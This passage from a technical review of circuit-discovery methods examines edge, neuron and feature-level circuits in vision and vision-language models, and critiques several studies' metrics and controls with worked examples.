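The first term is the effect of attending differently, and the second is the effect of copying different content. Suppose the head gives a zebra patch a weight of 0.6 and copies a value of 2 from it. In the inpainted picture, the weight is 0.1 and the value is 1. The patch's contribution falls from 1.2 to 0.1, and the formula assigns 1.0 of the fall to attention and 0.1 to content. If the content changed first, 0.5 would go to attention and 0.6 to content. The split therefore depends on which changes first, although the total for each patch stays the same.

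This split shows which patches the head read the signal from, but not where the signal entered the network. Attention, the only channel between patches according to *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), has already mixed information across the image by a late layer. An edge that reads from a savannah patch may therefore carry information about the zebra.

### Singular directions

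One can find out what a head sends by splitting its weights with singular value decomposition. The product of the head's value and output matrices turns what the head reads into what it writes. The decomposition rewrites this product as a sum of maps, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. In ViT-B and GPT-2 small, a head has at most 64 of these maps, plus one for its constant terms. An edge score splits into one term per map, just as it splits into one term per neuron.

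Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in this way. They trained a mask to remove as many directions as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. The mask replaces a removed direction's input with its corrupted value, except in the matrices that determine attention, where it scales the direction down.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
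|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.8% | – | – | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the last two tasks as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 33% on one of them. Exact match may be too strict for that task, because many years are correct answers, but the masked model still doesn't reproduce the full model's choices.

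A good example is a head in layer 9 that matters for indirect object identification (IOI). One of its directions separates names from actions, with an average activation of 3.5 on words like "Mary" and −4.4 on words like "gave". Another direction activates on names, often more strongly at the first mention. A third activates almost only on the first word of the text. An edge from this head could carry any of these signals, and patching the whole edge would not distinguish them.

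However, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that singular directions need not, for any formal reason, match meaningful functions. The decomposition forces the directions to be at right angles, so if a head writes two related signals along similar directions, the method will mix them. The masks also change a direction for every receiver at once, so the results describe what a head computes, not what it sends along a particular edge.

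Related methods decompose the matrix that combines a head's query and key to explain why the head attends where it does. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses this to trace the attention of GPT-2's heads on the IOI task back to the outputs of small sets of earlier heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the signals that make a head attend from one word to another, and reports that many of these signals can be described briefly in words. These methods are useful for the query and key edges that RelP scores as 0.

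### Edges between single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes individual MLP neurons the nodes of the graph, with a separate node for each neuron at each token position. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of a source and a target neuron, the edge between them has the weight

$$\text{weight}(s \to t) = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

RelP's rules apply to the derivative. This version needs no corrupted input, because it compares the source's activation with zero. The weight estimates how much of the target's activation comes from the source, but a strong edge into a neuron that has nothing to do with the answer isn't interesting. The paper therefore rescales it to an attribution flow:

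$$\text{flow}(s \to t) = \frac{\text{weight}(s \to t)}{a_t}\, R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the target's own RelP score, its estimated contribution to the output. If the source's activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.5, the edge has a weight of 1. If the target's activation is 4, the source supplies a quarter of it. If $R_t$ is 8, the flow is a quarter of that, or 2.

With RelP, $R_t$ is the target's activation times the gradient of the output, so $a_t$ cancels. The flow is then the source's activation times the source's effect on the target times the target's effect on the output. This is nearly the neuron-pair term from the split above, with 0 as the corrupted value. But the derivative also includes routes through attention heads, so one neuron-to-neuron edge can combine many of the edges in a graph like Vi-CD's.

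### How sparse are neuron circuits?

The paper tests its circuits on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. In one of them, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", not "has". The researchers used 300 training pairs per template to choose neurons and tested them on 40 others. They set neurons outside the circuit to their average activations. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which is the performance that remains when they remove the circuit from the network. Completeness uses the same scale as faithfulness, but 0 is best.

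Circuit size depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which required circuits about 100 times larger than those built from the activations inside the block. With integrated gradients and ten backward passes, circuits built from activations were still somewhat larger than those built from the learned features discussed below. RelP closed this gap with one backward pass, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

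The edges are much less sparse. The researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per example, and ranked those edges by flow. RelP did better than integrated gradients, and did best when it blocked routes through intermediate MLP neurons, so that each edge's score measured a direct effect. Even then, it needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. The paper gives this as 10% of the candidates, but by its own count it would be 20%. Each neuron keeps about 100 outgoing edges on average.

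It's also doubtful that this tested edges. According to the paper, a neuron leaves the circuit when all its incoming or all its outgoing edges have been removed, and the evaluation sets the removed neurons to their averages. The formula leaves a discarded edge in place if both its neurons remain. If the code follows the formula, the 80% measures how well the remaining neurons perform with all their connections intact, as in source-level evaluation.

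RelP's advantage may be limited to fine-grained units. In the paper's test on MIB's graph of whole heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, RelP's average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.10.

### Labels, and neurons with several meanings

A further experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 high-scoring neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose labels seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer as expected for five of the groups, but not for the one labelled "state". In most of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron from the capital group changed the answer from the capital to the state.

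This is good evidence that some neurons have an identifiable role, but it doesn't show whether the other 234 do. Scaling a neuron also changes what it sends along all of its edges.

The labels can be misleading. A language model wrote them by describing the texts that activate each neuron most. In the agreement circuits, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun has a label about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for its positive activations and one about references to objects or concepts for its negative ones. When the researchers read the examples themselves, they found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English. Neither label mentions this property, although the task depends on it.

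Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a label for one edge doesn't need to cover all of them. A neuron that activates for both stripes and ship masts could still have a clear role in a zebra circuit, as long as the zebra photographs contain no masts. The label may fail on new images that contain masts.

### Learned features

Sparse autoencoders are designed to avoid this problem. They are small networks trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, ideally has a single meaning. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

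Marks and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark and code the neuron paper reuses, built circuits from autoencoder features. Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) use transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer on a single prompt. The method holds the attention weights fixed so that effects between features become linear. The graph can therefore trace what the attention heads copied, but not why they attended where they did.

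Features only approximate the sender's output. An edge score still splits exactly into terms, but one of them is the reconstruction error, the part of the output that the features miss. If an edge scores 0.3 and the error accounts for 0.2, labels for the features explain only a third of the score. A transcoder can also match a block's output while computing it differently. Neurons have neither problem and need no extra training. According to the neuron paper, Anthropic compared its features only with neurons chosen by activation size, not by gradient scores, so it's unclear how much the features improve on well-chosen neurons.

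The best evidence for using features rather than neurons in vision models comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream of a ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

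The method builds a circuit for an image by starting from the features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then moves back one layer at a time, keeping the features with the strongest edges into those already chosen. For the ViT, ranking features by their total effect gave a faithfulness of 64.9%. Selecting them by their edges raised this to 74.2%, and correcting noisy gradients raised it to 94.1%. The table shows faithfulness after both steps, averaged over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images.

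| Model | Neuron circuits | Feature circuits | Random feature circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

The comparison may understate how well neurons work, because the "neurons" here seem to be coordinates of the residual stream rather than activations inside MLP blocks. This choice can matter a great deal. In Llama, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Until someone repeats the vision experiment with MLP activations, the table is stronger evidence that features work well than that neurons work poorly.

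The feature circuits are easy to read. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's circuit has features for green in the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, and for Granny Smiths from layer 9. The circuit for a freight car included a feature for graffiti, a misleading cue. In seven classes with known misleading cues, removing the cue's feature made the model better at distinguishing images of the object from images of only the cue. The average area under the ROC curve on that test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

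But these circuits can't label the edges that Vi-CD finds, because they link the residual stream in one layer to the residual stream in the next and skip the heads and MLP blocks in between. Splitting the signal along one of Vi-CD's edges into features would require an autoencoder trained on the sender's own output. The reconstruction error would also matter, since the autoencoders used for these circuits could leave up to 15% of the variance unexplained.

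### Neurons in vision circuits

Earlier work on vision circuits mostly used neurons, channels or features as its units, according to Żukowska and colleagues. In their summary, PURE separates a neuron with several meanings into a circuit for each concept. A method by Rajaram and colleagues links units across layers by how strongly they are functionally connected. A third method searches vision transformers for influential neuron paths, which are sequences of neurons that together drive a prediction. These methods can supply candidate neurons, but none was designed to find what passes along a given edge between two blocks.

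The closest to that seems to be a study of CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, labelled MLP neurons by what they send through later attention heads to the output. Simpler measures had not worked. What MLP neurons write directly to the output hardly varies between images, and when one removes a neuron, others make up for it. The researchers therefore calculated the effect of neuron $n$ as

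$$\phi_n = \sum_h \sum_i \left(p_i\, a_i^h\right)\left(P\, W_h\, w_n\right)$$

The first sum runs over the heads $h$ in later layers and the second over positions $i$ in the image. The neuron's activation at a position is $p_i$, and $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives that position when it updates the class token. The second bracket is a fixed vector, obtained by passing the neuron's output vector $w_n$ through the head's value and output matrices $W_h$ and the final projection $P$. The result lies in the space that CLIP uses to compare images with text, so one can describe it in words.

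Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images, and nearly all of the effect that mattered for accuracy lay along a single direction. Approximating that direction with a sum of 128 text descriptions per neuron kept the model close to its original accuracy. The strongest effects came from neurons in layers 8 to 10.

Many neurons had several meanings. The descriptions for one neuron in layer 9 included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate pictures meant to fool CLIP. When the task was to tell dogs from deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures succeeded, compared with 6.3 for the best alternative method. On the other four tasks, only 5 to 8 out of 100 succeeded, but this was still more than for any alternative. The descriptions therefore capture something that affects CLIP's answers.

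These labels combine all of a neuron's routes through later heads. Because the formula is a sum over heads, labelling individual edges would need only a small change to the method. For example, keeping only the heads in layer 10 would show what the neuron sends along the edge from its MLP block to that layer's attention input. The edge labels would still leave out any effect on queries and keys, and any route that passes through a later MLP block.

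### Testing a label on one edge

Suppose someone claims that ten neurons in layer 5's MLP block send information about stripes to the attention heads in layer 8. Switching the neurons off wouldn't test this, because it changes what every later component receives. The test should patch only those neurons, along only that edge. If $S$ is the set of ten neurons, one runs the network on the clean image and changes the input of layer 8's attention to

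$$\text{in}_v + \sum_{j \in S} (s'_j - s_j)\, w_j$$

All other components still receive the block's ordinary output. The main result is the fall in the zebra logit compared with the fall from patching the whole edge. If patching the whole edge lowers the logit by 1.0 and patching the ten neurons lowers it by 0.8, the ten neurons carry most of the signal. Patching only the block's other 3,062 neurons is also worthwhile, since a large fall there would mean that some of them carry the signal too.

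Two controls would make the result more convincing. One patches ten other neurons from the same block whose activations change by about as much. The other patches the original ten along a different edge, such as the one to layer 10. If the second control does as much damage as the original patch, the neurons' effect isn't specific to the original edge.

Inpainting removes the whole zebra, so none of this tests whether the label "stripes" is accurate. Testing the label requires corrupted images that change a single property, such as a photograph edited to give the zebra a plain brown coat. If the label is right, patching the ten neurons with activations from that image should lower the zebra logit nearly as much as before, while activations from an image that keeps the stripes but changes the animal's pose should have little effect. The test images should be new, because a label written to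 fit a neuron's strongest examples will match those examples anyway.

For an edge from an attention head, the same test works with singular directions or source positions in place of neurons. Source positions need care because a head's attention weights add up to 1. When the corrupted run moves attention away from one position, other positions gain weight, and patching only the first gives a total the head could never produce.

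## Circuits for retrieval, grounding and generated answers

Every search described so far reduces the network's output to one number, such as the zebra logit, and measures how much each edge changes it. A ranking of captions, a box around an object or a written answer isn't a single number. Moving the search to such outputs involves four choices:

- the scalar, which is the number the search tries to preserve
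- the corrupted input, which determines what information the circuit has to carry
- the output node, where the graph ends and the gradients start
- the success measure, which tests the finished circuit and should differ from the scalar

Published circuit studies have made these choices for one-word answers, multiple-choice questions and robot actions. The definitions below for caption retrieval, boxes, masks and longer answers follow the same principles, but they are illustrations and have not been tested.

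### Retrieval: the gap between two captions

In image-to-text retrieval, a model ranks a pool of captions for a photograph. CLIP ranks them by similarity, just as it ranks class names when it classifies, so the image side of the search needs little change. The output node is still the photograph's final vector $v$. For a right caption $t^+$ and a wrong one $t^-$, a natural scalar is the gap

$$M = s(v, t^+) - s(v, t^-) = v \cdot (t^+ - t^-)$$

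The second form holds when all the vectors have length 1. It shows that anything the two captions have in common drops out.

For example, a photograph shows a zebra drinking from a river. The right caption is "A zebra drinks from a river" and the wrong one is "A horse drinks from a river". The corrupted picture shows a horse instead of the zebra.

| Run | Zebra caption | Horse caption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
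| Full network, zebra photograph | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Full network, horse picture | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Circuit | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

On the normalised scale, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.04 + 0.06)/(0.06 + 0.06), or 0.83.

The choice of scalar matters more if the corrupted picture shows only the river. Suppose patching edge A, which carries the presence of an animal, lowers both similarities by 0.05. Patching edge B, which carries stripes, lowers the similarity to the zebra caption by 0.03 and raises the similarity to the horse caption by 0.02. If the scalar is the similarity to the right caption, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.03. If it is the gap between the two similarities, A scores 0 and B scores 0.05. A would matter again if the wrong caption described an empty river, so the wrong caption determines whether the circuit is for telling a zebra from a horse or from an empty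 river.

Like MIB's logit difference, the gap compares only two answers, so preserving it doesn't guarantee correct retrieval. If the circuit gives a third caption, "Zebras cross a dusty plain", a similarity of 0.30, that caption ranks first and the right one second. The success measure should therefore be recall at $k$ (R@$k$), the share of photographs whose right caption is among the top $k$ in the whole pool. One could also change the scalar to subtract the similarity of the highest-scoring wrong caption. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) does this with multiple-choice answers. But the highest-scoring wrong caption may change during the search.

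Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the photograph's vector. If an edge makes this vector 25% longer without changing its dot product with any caption, every similarity falls by a fifth. The gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.048, so a search could keep the edge even though it doesn't change the captions' ranking. Holding the length constant when calculating gradients would prevent this, much as RelP and GIM do with layer normalisation.

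CLIP also has a separate transformer for text. The image and text graphs share no edges, and their outputs are combined only in the final similarity, so one can search either graph for a circuit while holding the other's output fixed. The two circuits still need to be tested together, because the similarity multiplies their outputs.

### The RoCOCO test

Żukowska and colleagues come closest to an edge-level study of retrieval. They used RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts danger-related words, such as the names of weapons, into captions for everyday photographs and measures how often a model retrieves one of these altered captions for a harmless photograph. They reused the edges that Vi-CD had found for classifying assault rifles, revolvers and rifles in OpenCLIP, rather than searching for a retrieval circuit. They then steered the image encoder away from the weapon directions at those edges'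 senders and left the text encoder unchanged.

The table shows their results at a steering strength of 0.4, averaged over three random seeds.

| Edges steered | Manipulated captions retrieved | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68% | 40.42% |
| Assault rifle circuit | 5.15% | 42.36% |
| Random edges, same number | 9.09% | 41.69% |
| Revolver circuit | 5.69% | 42.01% |
| Random edges, same number | 9.23% | 41.49% |
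| Rifle circuit | 4.86% | 43.47% |
| Random edges, same number | 8.79% | 41.95% |

Steering the circuits more than halved the error rate. Steering random edges achieved about 40% of that reduction, and the difference between the two is much larger than the variation between seeds. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge that steering any set of edges seems to suppress danger-related information to some extent. Random steering also slightly raised the share of correct captions ranked first, so most of the circuits' improvement on that measure isn't specific to them.

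A stricter control would steer the edges of a church circuit, using the same weapon directions. Circuits for different classes share many edges, and random edges don't reproduce this overlap. If steering the church circuit worked as well as steering the rifle circuit, the effect would come from edges used to recognise objects in general.

The error rate also covers only harmless photographs, so a model that could no longer recognise weapons at all would have a very low error rate. One would need to check that the steered model still finds the right caption for a photograph that does show a rifle.

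Even with these controls, the experiment would show only that edges found by classification influence retrieval. It wouldn't show that they are enough for retrieval, because the researchers never ran the task with only those edges clean.

### Boxes: why overlap is a poor scalar

In grounding, a model often draws a box around what a phrase refers to, whereas in detection it draws one around every object it can recognise. The usual success measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is Jaccard similarity applied to the areas of the predicted and true boxes.

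IoU works well for judging a finished circuit but badly as a scalar for gradients. Suppose the true box is 10 units wide and the predicted box has the same size but is $d$ units too far to the right. The IoU is $(10 - d)/(10 + d)$ until $d$ reaches 10, and 0 after that. If patching an edge reduces $d$ from 12 to 11, the prediction has improved, but the IoU and its gradient are still 0. This will happen often, because the model may box a different animal in the corrupted run. In EAP-IG, every blend in which the boxes don't overlap would contribute nothing.

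A simple substitute is the total distance between the predicted box's coordinates and the true box's. When the predicted box moves from 12 units away to 11, its left and right sides each get one unit closer, so the total falls from 24 to 22. If the model chooses among a fixed set of regions, the difference in score between the right region and a wrong one can be used in the same way as the gap between captions.

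ACDC and Vi-CD don't need gradients, so they could use IoU directly, but they shouldn't use the common pass mark of 0.5. Suppose the box starts 1 unit off and each deleted edge moves it another half unit. After four deletions, the box is 3 units off and the IoU is 0.54, which still passes, so those deletions appear harmless. The fifth lowers the IoU to 0.48, and the circuit fails.

A detector typically produces many candidate boxes, and patching may change which one fits the object best. To avoid comparing two different boxes, one can choose a candidate in the clean run and use it as the output node throughout the search. The search can measure either that candidate's class score, to look for edges that determine how the detector classifies the object, or its coordinates, to look for edges that determine where the detector locates it.

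For grounding, one can leave the picture unchanged and corrupt the phrase. If "the zebra on the left" becomes "the zebra on the right", both zebras are still visible. Edges that only help to recognise zebras then carry similar values in both runs, so the search mainly targets edges that use the word "left". Corrupting the picture instead, by inpainting over the left zebra, would lead to a different circuit.

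### Instructions in robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used this kind of corruption on two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. These models receive camera images and an instruction, and output movements. The tests used 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations. The units studied were whole layers of the module that generates actions, so the researchers didn't extract a circuit.

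Both models generate actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement. If $x_0$ is the noise and $x_1$ the demonstrated movement, the model sees the blend $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ and has to predict the direction from one to the other. The scalar is its squared error:

$$L = \left\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the prediction and $o$ is the information from the images and the instruction. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the noise is 1 and the demonstrated movement is 5, so the target is 5 − 1 = 4. With the right instruction, the model predicts 3.8 and the loss is 0.04. Changing "left" to "right" in the instruction moves the prediction to −2 and raises the loss to 36. If restoring one layer's clean activation then moves the prediction to 2, the loss falls to 4, and the layer's effect is 4 − 36 = −32.

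Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. Reversing directions and deleting the instruction had a strong effect on both models. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This suggests that the model makes little use of the object's name, possibly because the benchmark's fixed scenes are enough to identify the task.

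The scalar limits what these results can show because the researchers always compared the prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a model that follows it will have a large error, but so will a model that is confused by the change. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they measure whether language influences the action, not whether the model understands the language. Distinguishing a model that follows the reversed instruction from a confused one would require a demonstration of that instruction.

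They also compared attribution patching, the gradient estimate, with exact patching on a subset of layers. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so anyone using EAP on such a model should check some scores by exact patching first. In π0.5, the estimates were usually too small. This more likely comes from non-linear steps inside the network than from the curve of the squared error, which on its own makes the estimate too large. In the example above, the slope at −2 is −12, so a straight line predicts a change of −48 instead of −32.

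The signs of the effects are harder to interpret than their sizes. By the paper's formula, an effect is negative when restoring the clean activation reduces the error. But the paper suggests that effects in the last layers are negative because the corrupted instruction had improved the prediction, which would make these effects positive under the formula.

### Masks: many outputs at once

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it has thousands of outputs for one picture. Averaging them into one number can hide the ones that matter. Suppose a zebra covers 100 pixels, 90 in its interior and 10 along its outline. The zebra logit exceeds the next-highest logit by 5 for the interior pixels and by 1 for the outline pixels.

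| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching it | Inside margins fall by 0.3 | Outline margins fall by 2 |
| Fall in the average margin | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Pixels that change label | 0 | 10 |
| Rise in the average loss | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The average margin ranks A above B, although only B changes the mask. The last row uses the negative log-probability of the correct label, calculated as if there were only two labels. This loss hardly changes for pixels the model labels confidently, so it ranks B far above A.

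The average also has to include pixels outside the zebra. Otherwise, a circuit that labels the whole picture "zebra" would look perfect. If 100 of a picture's 1,000 pixels show the zebra, such a circuit gets all 100 right, but its mask has an IoU of only 0.1. A zebra circuit that answers "zebra" for every animal has the same problem, but here a single photograph is enough to reveal it.

A circuit search on a segmentation model can use the same clean and corrupted pictures as Vi-CD, but it needs a different output node. OpenCLIP classifies from the class token, whereas a segmentation model needs the final vector at every patch. An edge could then matter only for patches on an object's outline, and a search that includes or excludes it at all positions together wouldn't show this. Treating the 50 positions in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 separately would increase the graph from 2,041 edges to about 100,000.

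### Generated answers

A vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time. If the answer is a single token, the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one works as it does in text. For a longer answer $y$ to an input $x$, one can add the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is calculated with the model already given the earlier tokens of the right answer, $y_{<t}$, which affects what the circuit will contain. Suppose the answer "zebra" consists of the tokens "ze" and "bra". With the zebra in the picture, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.98. With the zebra removed by inpainting, they are 0.01 and 0.97. The first token contributes 3.91 to the difference in log-probability and the second contributes only 0.01, because "bra" is easy to predict from "ze" without the picture. To find edges that carry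 visual information, it may be better to use only the token where the right and wrong answers first differ.

The sum is also weak evidence of what the circuit will write on its own. If the circuit matches the full model on each token with 95% probability, independently, it will reproduce a 20-token caption only 36% of the time. A wrong token also changes the input for all later ones. The success measure should therefore use text that the circuit generates freely.

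### Text and image versions of the same question

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, avoided these difficulties by using only questions with one-word answers. They wanted to know why vision-language models do better when given information as text than as an image. They wrote five tasks in both forms, including counting objects, arithmetic and recalling facts. For example, the model counts the bananas either in a picture or in a list of words.

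Their circuit components were whole attention heads or single MLP neurons, each at a specific position in the input. The corrupted input was another prompt from the same task with a different answer. They scored the components by applying EAP-IG's method to nodes, using the logit difference between the two answers. They then took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, this circuit contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions.

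They then divided each circuit into three parts. The data part covers the image or its text equivalent, the query part covers the question, and the generation part covers the last position, where the model produces the answer. The second column gives the overlap between the text and image circuits, averaged over three models and rescaled so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

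| Part of the circuit | Overlap | Effect of swapping it between text and image circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 0.12 | Little effect |
| Generation | 0.38 | Little effect |

The swaps show that low overlap in the query and generation parts doesn't mean the model processes text and images differently there. Similarly, the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues differed in structure but worked on each other's inputs. Only the data parts seem to process text and images differently. But keeping a component also keeps all its connections, as in source-level evaluation, so we don't know whether edge circuits would be as interchangeable.

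Nikankin and colleagues used this result to improve the models. The vectors for an image become more similar to those for the equivalent text in later layers, perhaps too late for the model to use them when processing the question. They therefore copied these vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap. They chose the layers that gave the best results, which would tend to produce some improvement by itself. Doing the same with text gave a smaller gain than with images in about 79% of cases, so extra processing explains only part of the benefit.

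### Yes-or-no questions about absent objects

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* covers questions such as "Is there a fork in the picture?" when there is no fork. Its units are also components, but larger ones, each being either all of a layer's attention heads together or the layer's MLP block. The scalar is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The researchers added noise to the image, restored one component at a time and measured the effect on 1,000 questions in each of five models.

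They assigned components with a greater effect on questions the model answered correctly to the "grounding pathway", and those with a greater effect on errors to the "hallucination pathway". The main finding is that grounding components push towards the right answer when the model is correct and towards the wrong one when it hallucinates.

Much of this reversal follows from the choice of scalar. Suppose noise reduces the gap to 0 and restoring a component recovers a quarter of the clean run's gap. If the model is correct with a clean gap of 4, restoring the component adds 1. If the model is wrong with a clean gap of −2, it adds −0.5. In both cases the component moves the output towards the model's own answer, so measuring the gap in favour of that answer would remove the reversal. The sorting also contributes, because it selects grounding components by their larger effect on correct answers.

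The intervention is stronger evidence. Scaling down the hallucination components reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, while scaling down random components did not consistently reduce hallucinations. But a model can start answering "no" more often without this being clear from its overall accuracy. Suppose half of 400 questions are about objects that are present, and false "yes" answers fall from 26 to 6. That alone would raise accuracy by five percentage points. If accuracy instead falls by two points, the model must be missing 28 more objects that are present. It would be better to report false "yes" and false "no" answers separately.

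Some of the effects are also small. In LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell from 5% to 3% on 400 test questions, a difference of at most eight answers.

Scaling the same components in the same way had mixed effects on another benchmark. Errors about whether an object exists fell by 10–42% in four of the five models, and errors about relations between objects fell by 36–47% in three. Only two models improved noticeably on attributes such as colour, by 17% and 23%. So a circuit found with one kind of question may work for a related kind, but this needs testing in each model.

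### Feature graphs for one token

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses features as its units and doesn't need a corrupted image. It traces back from up to ten likely next tokens, chosen to cover at least 95% of the probability, through the features active on one image and prompt. These tokens are all candidates for one position, so a graph explains the next token, not a whole caption. The graph starts where image vectors enter the language model, so it leaves out the vision encoder, the part most like the networks that Vi-CD studies.

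In one example, the prompt is "This is the planet" and the picture shows Mars. The researchers turned off the features for the appearance of Mars and turned on those from a similar graph for Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. In another example, the model adds 1 and 2 written in a picture, and its middle layers contain visual features for the numeral 3. The researchers suggest that the model does part of the arithmetic with visual features, but say it is hard to distinguish features that calculate the answer from those that only represent it.

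These interventions changed a copy of the model in which transcoders replaced the MLP blocks, so the original model may react differently. The features were also grouped by hand, which the researchers say makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They studied only Gemma-3-4B. The examples are useful for suggesting what a circuit might do, but they provide no score to compare with the faithfulness of an edge-level circuit.

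### Edges for whole training examples

Lee and colleagues do use edges, in a text-only model. They wanted to know what makes a training example useful, and then generate more useful examples. They scored science questions by how easily a model learns them, how much they challenge it, and how well they match the target task. For each measure, they ran EAP-IG on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the highest- and lowest-scoring questions.

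They added random noise to the whole question because changing one word wouldn't remove everything that matters about it. They used the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong answer, since the three measures can't supply gradients. All six circuits therefore come from the same scalar and differ only in the questions used to find them. These circuits may be for answering different sets of questions rather than for what makes a question useful.

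The ablation results are consistent with this doubt. Switching off the 250 highest-scoring edges, about 0.3% of the total, destroyed the ranking of questions, while switching off random edges had much less effect. But any score based on a model's answers will also drop if the model can no longer answer the questions. For the measure of challenge, switching off the circuit from high-scoring questions lowered the average score by 0.637, and switching off the circuit from low-scoring questions lowered it by 0.636. A better test would compare each circuit's effect on its own measure with its effect on the other two.

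Lee and colleagues also changed the faithfulness formula, so that it ignores the direction of the effect:

$$\frac{|T_{\text{circuit}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}{|T_{\text{full}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}$$

If the full model has a margin of 4 and the corrupted one has 0, a circuit with a margin of −4 scores 1, although it favours the wrong answer as strongly as the full model favours the right one. This formula measures how much influence the edges have, but not whether they reproduce the behaviour.

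The researchers generated new questions by steering modules and attention heads taken from the circuits, but they didn't trace the edges that produced the new text. In one comparison, students trained partly on unsteered questions reached 82.8% accuracy, and those trained on steered questions reached 83.1%, a difference within the reported variation. Selecting the best steered questions raised accuracy to 84.8%, while the same selection on unsteered questions gave 82.3%. Steering therefore seems to help mainly by providing better candidates for selection.

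### Where edges remain untested

Of the six studies above, only two select edges, and neither selects them for the output that it finally tries to change.

| Study | Units | Scalar used to find them | Output finally tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Edges | Logit of a weapon class | Ranking of captions |
| Lee and colleagues | Edges | Right answer minus best wrong answer | Usefulness of generated questions |
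| Nikankin and colleagues | Components at each position | Logit difference | One-word answers |
| *Dual-Pathway Circuits* | Attention and MLP blocks | Logit difference between "yes" and "no" | Yes-or-no answers |
| *Circuit Tracing* | Features | Logits of likely next tokens | The next word |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Layers | Error in the predicted movement | The same error |

None of these studies finds circuit edges for a bounding box, a segmentation mask or a generated image. They therefore can't show whether Vi-CD's advantage over EAP-IG extends to such outputs, or whether a model uses the same edges to locate a zebra as to name one.

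One could adapt the loss from the robot study to image generators, since flow matching can also turn noise into a picture. The scalar would be the error in predicting a picture that fits the prompt, and the corrupted input would replace "zebra" with "horse" in the prompt. But generation takes many steps, and the edges that determine the layout in an early step may differ from those that add stripes later. Researchers would have to search these steps separately before assuming that one circuit covers them all.

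Retrieval is the easiest task to start with, because Vi-CD already runs on OpenCLIP's image encoder. One could search for a circuit using the gap between an image's similarity to a zebra caption and its similarity to a horse caption. One could then measure R@1 on new photographs against the full pool of captions, with only the selected edges clean. Running the existing zebra circuit on the same test would show whether a circuit found using classification is enough for retrieval.

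## Tracking a circuit through training

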